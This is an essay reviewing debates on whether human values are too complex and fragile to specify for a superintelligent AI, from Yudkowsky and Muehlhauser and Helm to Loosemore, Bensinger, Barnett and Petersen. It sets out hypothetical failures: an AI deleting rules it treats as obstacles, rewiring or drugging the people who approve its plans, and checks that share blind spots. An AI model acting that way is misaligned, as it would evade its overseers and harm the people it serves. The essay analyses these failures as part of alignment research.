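*Machine ethics and superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), a three-page paper for a Tokyo conference, came first. It addressed the academic field of machine ethics, which tries to make artificial agents safer. The field usually deals with machines whose abilities fall between those of existing robots and people, and it expects designers to improve them step by step within a human society. Shulman and colleagues thought this a fair picture of the near future, but pointed out that these assumptions make a desirable agent much easier to design and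 might not hold for machines that match or surpass people. If a hospital robot gives bad advice, a nurse can overrule it and the manufacturer can fix the next model. The warning would matter even if human values were simple, because a machine that nobody can overrule is dangerous whenever its builders make a mistake.

### Yudkowsky's conference paper

In 2011, Yudkowsky contributed "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" to AGI-11, a conference in Mountain View, California. He circulated a longer version under a bolder title, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which combines the complexity and fragility claims.

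Yudkowsky was answering two common reactions to the problem of Friendly AI. Some people immediately propose a simple design they think is enough. Others reject the problem, saying it is undesirable or unnecessary to constrain what we create.

The paper's nine references seem to follow the order of citation, and they outline the argument. The first is a website's collection of programming mistakes. In one, a student told his program to print the answer before calculating it, expecting the computer to put the instructions in the sensible order, but nothing in the computer represented his intention. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hibbard in 2006, when he wrote that the AI is its code.

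Ray Kurzweil held in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the safeguards of a lesser one. This is a reasonable fear if the safeguards restrain a machine with conflicting goals, but a machine has no motive to escape its own goal. Omohundro had argued that most advanced AIs would try to protect their goals from change, and Schmidhuber had designed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change serves its present goal. If they are right, a self-improving AI keeps the goal it starts with, so its builders can't count on later versions to correct a badly specified one.

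Yudkowsky then cites Hibbard's proposal, Hibbard's defence of it, and a 1976 essay by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott had mocked researchers who named a piece of their program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. A goal named "happiness" invites the same mistake. Yudkowsky next cites Frankena's list of values and finally Nick Tarleton's account of coherent extrapolated volition, which matches the paper's recommendation that an AI should learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection.

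The paper gives more attention than the blog essays to people who see no problem to solve, and it responds to opponents' published work. But it cites nothing on the evolution of human desires, which had been Yudkowsky's main explanation for why there are so many. Without that explanation, Frankena's list shows only that values seem varied.

One reader complained online that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since nobody still seriously argued that a trivial goal would be enough. The reader thought that even Hibbard had something complex in mind when he wrote of keeping people happy, and had merely communicated it badly. The first claim is hard to sustain, because Schmidhuber, who had recommended compression progress as a goal for AI two years earlier, was the first-named editor of the volume in which the paper appeared. The second may be right about what Hibbard meant, but his machine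 would have had only what he wrote down.

### The Golem Genie

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also of the Singularity Institute, wrote a longer and more ambitious chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues. They announced its argument in a November 2011 abstract, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2011), and the chapter appeared in the book under the same title in 2012. The institute reissued it, with minor changes, as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

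Muehlhauser and Helm begin by dropping the word "intelligence" and using the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide range of environments. They avoid "intelligence" because people associate it with good qualities, which differ from place to place (Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance, for example), and so expect a very intelligent machine to have those qualities. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with high IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever explains this in people may have no counterpart in a machine.

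To test goals for such a machine, they imagine a genie that appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what its owner says. A golem told to polish a dish might polish it until it was as thin as paper.

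The Golem Genie is dangerous because of its "superpower" and its "literalness". Its superpower is the ability to reshape reality by efficient methods that nobody expects. Its literalness means that it recognises only precise rules and values and has no common sense to interpret them. The Outcome Pump had both properties, but its user only wanted to get a woman out of a building. The genie's owner has to supply a complete morality, which makes the story a test for moral philosophers.

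Muehlhauser and Helm expect the philosophers to fail, because for every consistent moral theory, somebody has found a case in which it gives a repugnant answer. A theory based on strict duties, for instance, might forbid you to stop and save a car crash victim because you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. Such a case is an embarrassment in a seminar, but the genie would act on the theory in every such case, and nobody could change its mind.

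### Moral theories as goals

A machine built to follow hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure, would produce different futures depending on how its programmer defined pleasure. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that maximised this gloss in people could add it to everything they felt, or rewire them to feel it while lying still on the ground. If the programmer instead counted any reward signal in any mind as pleasure, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each holding its reward signal at the highest number it could represent.

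A committed hedonist might accept one of these futures. Our dislike of them is evidence against hedonism only if we trust such reactions, and the experience machine experiments give some reason to doubt them. But the hedonist still has to choose between the definitions. Someone who thinks human pleasure is the only good would regard a universe of tiny reward counters as a waste.

Negative utilitarianism fails more quickly, because the machine can minimize human suffering by painlessly killing everyone. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to the theory in 1958.

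A machine built to satisfy people's desires might change them instead, even though that goal sounds safer because it lets people decide what is good. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why changing the desires might be easier. Many individuals have inconsistent preferences, which no world could fully satisfy. Different people's desires also conflict. If two sisters each want to be the sole owner of the same house, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy both if it rewires them to want only to lie on the ground. The same year, Hibbard admitted to a similar flaw in his own 2001 design.

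The machine could count only the desires people have before it acts. Few people want a machine to rewire them, so rewiring would score badly. This is a sensible repair, but it would give no weight to children not yet born and would bind everyone else to what they wanted when the machine was switched on. A machine that let desires change would need a way to tell whether people had changed their own minds or something had interfered with them.

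Muehlhauser and Helm next consider rules. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles and try to remove them, perhaps by deleting them from its code or by building another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, the programmer has to define their terms, such as "harm" and "humans" in "Do not harm humans." Defining harm as pain in the nervous system leads back to the problems with pleasure. Even a well-defined rule may forbid every option, since sometimes every available action, including inaction, harms someone.

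The remaining approach is to let the machine work out moral principles from examples. I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion, had suggested this in 1982. Muehlhauser and Helm object that the machine may generalise from a coincidence in the examples, and that a superintelligence will create situations unlike any of them. They illustrate the first objection with the story of the tanks, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it in 1992. The tanks are in sunshine in the Dreyfuses' version and under cloud in *Magical Categories*, which is one more sign that the story is a legend.

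They conclude that a goal has to be explicit to be safe. This doesn't fit well with the chapter's later recommendation to infer people's preferences from their behaviour and brain activity, which is also learning from cases and could go wrong in the same two ways.

They admit they have not shown that every moral theory would fail. They list 13 more, including contractarianism, virtue ethics and Ross's theory of duties, and invite readers to try them on the machine. The theories they examine in detail are among the easiest to show failing, because each would have the machine maximize a single quantity. Ross's theory would probably fail for another reason: applying it requires judgement when duties conflict, and a machine that follows instructions literally has none. A theory can therefore fail because it leads to a future we dislike, or because nobody has made it precise enough to use. The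 second kind of failure is better evidence that human values are hard to write down, since it doesn't depend on our reactions to strange futures.

### Choosing a face

The rest of the case comes from cognitive science, which Muehlhauser and Helm hoped would be stronger evidence than the genie. Their first example is an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2005. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but three times in each session used a card trick to hand them the other one.

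Out of 354 switches, participants noticed only 46, or 13%, at the time. Even with every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. The rest often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Someone who had chosen a solemn-looking woman, for example, explained the choice by saying, "I like her smile." (Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as male, but more than half were women.)

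Their other example is a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's team showed the word "walk" to the right half only, and the patient stood up and walked away. When they asked why, he answered with the left half, which had not seen the word, and said he was going to get a drink from the fridge.

Both experiments are good evidence that people can sincerely give a false account of their own motives, but they provide little evidence about how often people do so when a choice matters. Two photographs of strangers may be almost equally attractive, and someone who barely prefers one has little reason to remember which it was. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick on moral opinions. They altered the questionnaires of 160 volunteers so that two of each person's answers appeared to support the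 opposite view, and 69% accepted at least one altered answer. This supports the chapter's claim that we know our moral values no better than our tastes, at least for opinions that people give to a stranger on a questionnaire.

### Smells and clean hands

Muehlhauser and Helm also claim that trivial circumstances significantly affect moral judgement. They mention the smell of fresh bread, a foul-smelling novelty spray too faint to notice consciously, and whether a person feels clean. This part of their evidence looks weaker now than it did when they wrote.

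The 1994 study cited for the bread example supports it only weakly, because it measured how pleasant fragrances affect people's work and willingness to help, not how they judge right and wrong. The reference for cleanliness is a 2010 paper by Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues, who reported that people judge others more harshly when they feel clean. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey had reported the opposite, that cleanliness makes people more lenient.

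In 2014, David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the two experiments from the 2008 cleanliness paper with the original materials and many more participants. In one, participants unscrambled sentences containing words about cleanliness. In the other, they watched a disgusting film clip and then washed their hands. The table gives the difference between the clean group and the control group in standard deviations.

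| Experiment | Original result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness | 0.60 more lenient (40 people) | 0.01 more lenient (208 people) |
| Washing hands | 0.85 more lenient (43 people) | 0.01 harsher (126 people) |

Schnall replied that the new participants had judged the acts so severely that their answers left little room for a difference. Johnson and his colleagues reanalysed their data and still found no effect.

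The foul smell example comes from another 2008 paper, by Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and others, on whether disgust makes people judge more harshly. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of this question and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was strongest when a taste or smell caused the disgust. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to about zero.

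Losing these studies weakens the argument less than one might expect. Even if a bad smell really did make people judge more severely, hardly anyone would want an AI to do the same. We would treat the effect as an error and ask the AI to ignore it. Such studies could show that judgements are noisy, and therefore that a programmer can't simply copy them, but they could not add to the list of what people value.

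### Value in the brain

Muehlhauser and Helm use neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, to show that human motives are not simple. People's failure to see their own motives would not establish this, since they could fail to see simple motives too.

Economists since Milton Friedman had claimed only that people behave as if they maximised expected utility, not that their brains calculate it. Neuroscientists then found neurons in primates whose firing rates track each available action's expected value to the animal. Depending on the situation, the brain seems either to compare all the options and take the best, or to take the first one that reaches a threshold. If three options worth 6, 9 and 7 arrive in that order, the first method picks the 9, and the second, with a threshold of 5, picks the 6. Firing rates also vary at random, so the same person may choose differently on another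 day.

The values themselves come from at least two systems. The "model-free" system repeats whatever led to rewards before, and the "model-based" system predicts where an action will lead. Someone who sets out for a friend's house on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the road to the office is following the model-free system. The brain may also value a thing by adding up the values of its properties, and the total changes with what the person is looking at and whether she thinks she owns the thing. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

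### From messy brains to complex values

The words "as the brain encodes them" matter because a brain can use complicated machinery to apply a simple standard. It uses millions of neurons to add 15 and 15, and it gets tired and makes mistakes, but addition is still simple. To show that the standard is complex too, Muehlhauser and Helm would need to know which of the brain's valuations people would stand by, which the experiments don't show.

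People's ignorance of their own values is no better as evidence that those values are complex. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, yet their standard is simple. Johansson's experiment would have had the same result if people also had simple standards they couldn't explain.

The evidence does show that some easy ways of finding out people's values are unreliable. An AI project could not hand out questionnaires and build the answers into a machine, because people's reports about themselves are sometimes invented. It could not copy their choices either, because different systems in the same brain compete to make them. This makes human values difficult to specify, and "difficult to specify" is the phrase the chapter uses most. But a goal can be difficult to specify because it takes a long description or because it is hidden, and the complexity claim is only about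 the first reason.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the brain's model-based system might contain a fairly consistent utility function that rarely shows in behaviour because habits interfere. A method that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published in 2004 treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. If a woman chose between fruit and cake 100 times and took the cake 40 times, its estimate would probably be that she slightly prefers fruit. But if she took all 40 cakes on days when she walked past a bakery and an old habit took over, her model-based system may prefer fruit every time. Brain research might one day let us predict when habit will win, so that a machine inferring her preferences could leave those choices out.

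The proposal is ingenious, but it assumes that people would disown the habits. The chapter calls the simpler systems "blind" and "stupid", which fits the cake example. But a man who comforts a crying child before thinking may also be acting from habit, and he might be sorry if a machine discarded that habit as noise. A utility function could also be consistent and still be very long.

### The hope that reflection will simplify

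Muehlhauser and Helm point out that people have desires about their desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes his feelings did not depend on such accidents. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore end by suggesting that an AI might aim at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have, instead of working from a complete list of human values. Philosophers call this kind of account an "ideal preference" theory, and coherent extrapolated volition is one.

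Muehlhauser and Helm list several advantages. Moral progress could continue after somebody writes the goal. Contradictions within a person might disappear, and people who disagree because of a factual mistake might come to agree. The values that remained might also be simpler. They ask whether someone who could choose her own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream, a taste she got from natural selection and her culture. Dai had raised a similar possibility in *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, but as a doubt about the complexity claim, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm present it as part of the solution.

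The hope is plausible up to a point. *Value systematization*, a later essay on how values become coherent, describes the process as replacing existing beliefs with simpler ones that generalise better. But the simpler values could still be very complex. If a person's present values took a billion bits to describe and reflection removed 99% of them, the remaining ten million bits would still be about as long as two novels, and no programmer could write them out by hand.

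This hope is also in tension with the first half of the chapter, where the case against hedonism relies on our dislike of a universe full of tiny, blissful minds. If reflection can make us give up ice cream because our taste for it was an accident of evolution, it might make us give up that dislike for the same reason. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning evolutionary debunking, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what it implies for the values of AI systems. Anyone who trusts the dislike but expects reflection to remove other inherited tastes needs a way to distinguish between them.

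Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they leave several questions open: which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, whether a computer could do it in a reasonable time without causing unacceptable harm, and how far people's values would converge. Forethought later divided the question of convergence in two, since people might reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and still not care enough to act on it.

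The ideal preference theory fails the chapter's own test until someone answers these questions. A Golem Genie told to do what we would want if we knew more would also need a specification of how much more, and of who "we" are. The theory's only advantage over hedonism is that nobody has yet shown that a precise version would end badly.

Their list also includes the question of how resilient our values are to imperfect extrapolation. This is the fragility question, which the chapter leaves open. All of its evidence concerns whether values are complex and hard to specify. The claim that a near miss would be disastrous still rests on Yudkowsky's thought experiments.

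### Responses

*Singularity Hypotheses* printed short replies after many of its chapters. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú replied to Muehlhauser and Helm in at most two pages. Colin Allen, who had co-written a book on machine ethics with Wendell Wallach, replied to Yudkowsky's chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Under the heading "Friendly Advice?", Allen picked out Yudkowsky's opening warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and his closing remark that writing software that does what its users mean is a major technical challenge. In a review also titled *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a blogger wrote that the papers varied widely in quality but that some of the discussions of what ethics to build into an AI were fairly good.

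Richard Loosemore, who had co-written a different chapter of the book, attacked a similar scenario of Muehlhauser's in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Loosemore wrote that most people would take a person's proposal to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains as a sign of insanity, so it is strange to attribute the same plan to a superintelligence. The chapter's term "superoptimizer" partly answers this objection, because it means something that is good at achieving its goals, whether or not its goals or methods seem sane to us. But the definition doesn't show that the machines people actually build will be superoptimizers.

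Wallach and Vallor, in *Moral machines*, object to the vocabulary of utility functions, preferences and value optimizers. They argue that these terms are convenient for computer scientists but have no ethical significance of their own, and they ask what engineers lose by leaving out concepts that do. Virtue ethics was one of the 13 theories that Muehlhauser and Helm left for their readers to test. A virtue ethicist, who thinks that goodness consists in character and practical wisdom, might say that the Golem Genie is a poor examiner because it has neither and can't recognise them in anyone else. That would be a reason to build a different kind of machine, but it wouldn't make a machine that takes its instructions literally any safer.

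Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* cites the chapter as an example of the field's many negative results, but argues that thinking about how to program a morality can also help people decide which morality to hold. Muehlhauser and Helm would probably have agreed, since they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes philosophy honest". Still, a morality could be easy to program and wrong. For example, a goal of maximising paperclips is easier to make precise than any of the theories in the chapter.

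## Whether an AI that understands human values answers the argument

Muehlhauser and Helm gave their Golem Genie no common sense. Many readers doubt that a superintelligence could lack it, because they think a machine able to rebuild the world would surely know what its owner meant. This objection became more persuasive when language models trained on huge amounts of text began to give sensible answers to moral questions.

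Knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A machine watching the burning building might correctly predict that the person outside would be horrified by an explosion. It might also give an honest score to any outcome people described to it, low if the mother died and high if she walked out unhurt. Or it might act on those values and get her out alive. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A con man predicts feelings very well, but nobody can use him as an adviser, because he lies when it benefits him. A doctor who smokes can still give excellent advice about smoking.

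### Loosemore and Bensinger

Richard Loosemore argued that a machine which could not tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand most other things too. It might not know that a million amps would burn out its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. Loosemore (2014) developed the argument in an AI conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In a shorter statement, Loosemore added that such a machine would presumably have made similar mistakes throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

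Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, had answered an earlier version in September 2013, in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagined a critic who reasons that an AI too stupid to understand "Be Friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that an AI that does understand it can simply be told to be friendly. Bensinger replied that the AI may understand the instruction perfectly but have a goal that gives it no weight.

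Bensinger had two objections to the obvious remedy of giving the AI the goal of doing what people really mean. First, he argued that programmers have to write the goal into an early version of the AI, which he called the seed, before it understands much. The superintelligence that grows from the seed could tell them exactly what they should have written, but it would already be pursuing what they did write. Second, he doubted that "meaning" was easier to program than friendliness, since that one word might cover thousands of separate problems.

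The genie in Bensinger's essay follows its goal all too exactly, as Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It ignores the intention behind the goal, though people often take Bensinger's title to describe a disobedient genie.

### A machine that doubts its own conclusions

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore argued that the frightening scenarios depend on what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once a machine built on this doctrine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would have good reason to believe them.

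A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that the issue was infallibility about goals. A machine can treat every factual belief as fallible without treating its goal that way. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a recorded example as closely as possible. The machine can learn from the programmers' protest that they dislike the plan, and perhaps that they meant something else, but not that the drip will fail to produce the right chemistry.

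That reply seems correct for a machine with a goal of this form. Loosemore wanted a different machine, with "checking code" that compares its plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had discussed such checks in 2011 and approved of the idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that has to consult the programmers before it acts should ask them before rewiring them.

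Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different machines. Yudkowsky's is designed to get as much approval as possible, and one way to do that is to change the person who approves. Loosemore's needs approval before it takes any action, including rewiring someone. His design is safer, but its programmers would still have to decide what counts as an action, and the way the machine words its questions can win approval for a bad plan.

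Loosemore also proposed replacing the single explicit goal with thousands of weak constraints that all influence each decision. He thought human minds worked this way, so he could point to about seven billion working examples, while no one had built a general intelligence from logical statements. In the online discussion he argued that a monstrous plan would get through only if most of the relevant constraints failed at once and independently.

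It matters a great deal whether the checks fail independently. If five checks each miss 10% of bad plans and fail independently, all five will miss the same bad plan once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned from the same misleading examples, they could all miss it once in ten. One critic added that intelligent people have weighed many considerations and still favoured human extinction or compulsory sterilisation.

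Loosemore even expected a badly designed logical AI to notice the contradiction in its design and repair itself. The conference paper says the AI would make itself safe, while the LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that it would "probably" become safer. But the AI would need a reason to repair itself, and its existing goal might not provide one.

Another participant identified the question of whether one piece of software both understands human values and chooses plans, and I think most of the dispute depended on the answer.

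If the part of an AI that understands human values also evaluates its plans, better understanding should lead to better plans. But if separate parts do these jobs, the AI's understanding can improve indefinitely while its goal stays crude.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong contributor, noticed that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that March, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended when his literal words allowed something else. He thought this should make people at MIRI somewhat more optimistic.

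Barnett's argument is about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing a standard that reliably separates good outcomes from bad ones. He begins by denying that he is saying MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values, the claim readers most often attribute to him. An AI that understands people might still lie or stay silent, so its understanding alone does not provide a standard for judging outcomes. GPT-4 answers when asked, so people can use its judgements. Barnett expected later models that could handle more than text to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and he was willing to bet on it.

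His evidence that MIRI thought this part difficult comes mainly from 2016 and 2017. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic as fictional portrayals of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares also distinguished the choice of an objective from the machinery that pursues it, and said that both needed work.

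Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected two problems to be hard, writing down a good standard and getting an AI to care about it, and that the first now looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that value identification was completely solved. He argued that the complexity of value rules out only very naive plans, because it shows that an AI must learn human values, which nobody can write out by hand.

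MIRI had already said much of this in its 2017 agenda, which he quotes. MIRI argued there that nobody can program a rule that recognises cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples and might learn human intentions in the same way. It added that understanding an intention is not enough, since people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception. So MIRI expected learning to work in principle, and the surprise in GPT-4 was how early it worked.

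Bensinger's argument relied on timing. If machines understand people only once they are too powerful to correct, nobody can use that understanding to choose their goal. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. A later reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that people on LessWrong in 2007 thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill them. The reviewer added that by 2023 a language model could do this approximately and they were still alive.

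### How good the judgements have to be

Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average human. He thinks it unreasonable to ask for more, since "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" was about the judgements the Outcome Pump's user would make, not those of an ideal moral observer. One reply was that the harder a machine searches for ways to satisfy an objective, the more exact that objective needs to be.

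The Outcome Pump shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the user replaces the distance setting with a language model that always approves a proper rescue and wrongly approves one in a million of the outcomes that harm the mother. The pump resets unless the model approves. If a rescue had a 20% chance to begin with, wrongly approved outcomes have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.000001, so the odds are 250,000 to 1 in favour of a real rescue. If the rescue had a chance of one in a hundred million, the odds with the same model are about 100 to 1 in favour of a wrongly approved outcome. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for tasks with many ordinary good solutions, such as filling a cauldron, and weaker for a machine asked to achieve something very unlikely.

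How the situation is presented to the AI also matters. Yudkowsky's Arbital page on the subject describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 instead judged descriptions written by people, who had already decided what was relevant. For example, "She is now 150 metres from the building" leaves out that she is dead. Barnett acknowledged that he was talking about judgements of text.

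His evidence was also informal. He reported his experience with GPT-4 but did not measure how often its judgements agreed with people's, or how often it acted on its own judgements. In a better test of the link between judging and acting, a researcher would ask a model whether some action is wrong and then, separately, give it a task that is easier to finish by taking that action.

A year later, Barnett said he had written too carelessly, and he put more weight on behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 people on LessWrong commonly imagined an AI that would pursue a stated goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is a fair criticism of the broom as a picture of those models. But people can supervise and correct them, and Yudkowsky had predicted that even a machine whose only goal was to produce smiles would behave well under those conditions.

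### The note of May 2024 and the older texts

In his May 2024 note, Yudkowsky denied that "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" was about what a superintelligence could understand, as opposed to what it would have to want. He wrote that if it had been, its main example would have been an AI, not the Outcome Pump.

The older texts support Yudkowsky on the question of understanding. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could of course tell a smiley face from a person, and in 2008 he agreed with Legg that it would predict people very well. The 2007 essay says a safe genie must share the user's standards of judgement, which is more than knowing them.

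They also support Barnett's narrower reading. The user of the pump fails to state what she wants, before the question of whether the device will adopt it arises. "Magical Categories" argues that labelled examples do not settle which concept a machine has learned, and in his 2008 list for Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences could not describe a Friendly AI's values. He clearly thought that getting an adequate standard out of people and into a machine was hard. But he did not say in any of these texts that a machine could never learn one, and coherent extrapolated volition had depended on a machine doing so.

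The pump is not an AI, as Yudkowsky says, but this point is weaker than he suggests because the essay goes on to discuss genies of greater power and intelligence. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. Another said that someone who read the essays in 2024 would know their content better than someone who read them in 2008, and that this might apply to Yudkowsky himself.

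"Value is Fragile" is hardly affected if an AI understands human values. It concerns what happens when a mind that lacks one of those values controls the future, and such a mind could understand the missing value perfectly.

### Whether complexity still makes the problem harder

Barnett answered the note in the comments. He argued that if people have a function that scores outcomes reliably, an AI needs only to care about that function, which is simple to refer to however complicated it is inside. Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect scoring device would leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any chosen thing. The device also has to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, an AI that experimented with the button might find that drugging the person worked just as well.

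Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and supervisors could get help from tools that have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky said this brought in proposals made years after the essay. He said the essay's only point was that precise physical conditions fail to express what people want. Barnett had not disputed that point.

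Another commenter separated two arguments from complexity. The first is that complex values are harder to point to, so giving them to an AI takes more work. Barnett's scoring function is an answer to this argument. The second is that people don't know how to influence an AI's values at all, and whatever process sets them is unlikely to produce values as complicated as ours by itself.

Somebody objected that complexity adds little to the second argument, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a goal takes *N* bits to specify, the builders can fix *k* of them, and chance settles the rest. The probability of getting the right goal is

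2^(−(*N* − *k*))

If the builders have no control over the AI's goals (*k* = 0), even a 110-bit goal has only about a one in 10³³ chance of being right, so it hardly matters that human values take more bits to specify. If they control 100 bits, they get a 110-bit goal right about once in a thousand attempts and a 1,000-bit goal practically never. If they can make the AI adopt a standard that a model has already learned, they only need to specify the bits that point to it. Complexity therefore matters most when builders have some control over an AI's goals but cannot point it to something that already contains human values.

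One reader rejected the distinction in Yudkowsky's note altogether, arguing that the length of a description also measures how hard something is to learn to predict. That is roughly right, so a machine that predicts human judgements well must already hold most of the information. But the information might still not influence what the machine tries to do. Soares similarly wrote that most of the problem was pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all".

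### Petersen and goals that an AI has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen questions the separation, arguing that an AI with a complex goal would have to reason about what its goal is, and that this reasoning could make it ethical.

Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is unclear, because it leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at once, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn the answers. But to learn them, it needs a standard for which answers are correct. If the AI revises its goal to fit some deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot change what a person ultimately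 wants.

His way out is coherence. People often begin with a vague aim, such as a happy life, and make it more definite by fitting it together with their other aims and with what they believe. Coherence guides them without being one more thing they want. Petersen finds similar reasoning in a design that Bostrom discusses, in which an AI is uncertain which utility function is right and averages over the candidates:

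V(*o*) = Σ P(*U* is right) × *U*(*o*)

Here beliefs do affect what the AI pursues. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that its makers wanted useful paperclips and a 30% chance that they wanted paperclips of any kind. One plan makes 1,000 useful clips and another makes a million useless ones. If the AI scores each plan by the expected number of clips its makers wanted, the useful plan scores 1,000 and the useless one 300,000, so a fairly well-informed AI chooses badly. If the best plan under each utility function instead scores 1, the useful plan wins by about 0.7 to 0.3. Somebody has to choose the scale and the test of which function is right, and Petersen admits that how to specify that test is a mystery.

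Petersen then extends coherence across time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will refuse when the day comes, so she has to plan to have thugs drag her there. She seems to be working against herself. A coherent agent, Petersen argues, has to treat its later selves as partners in one project. Because software can copy and divide itself, he thinks an AI would find no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants, or between its earlier selves and its designers. It would ask why its designers wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Since the designers are connected to everyone else, it would end up looking for a goal that fits everyone's goals.

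The backward step is the weakest. An AI can treat its designers' intentions as evidence about what its goal means without being bound by them. Children often knowingly choose something other than what their parents hoped for, and this doesn't make them incoherent. Petersen mentions the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula might aim at as much suffering as possible. He replies that a superintelligence would also have the right beliefs about selves and successors, but Caligula could have those beliefs and still not care.

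Petersen allows for another exception, in which programmers can describe a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. The AI would then have nothing to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and if each were independent and 82% likely, the chance that all six hold would also be about 30%.
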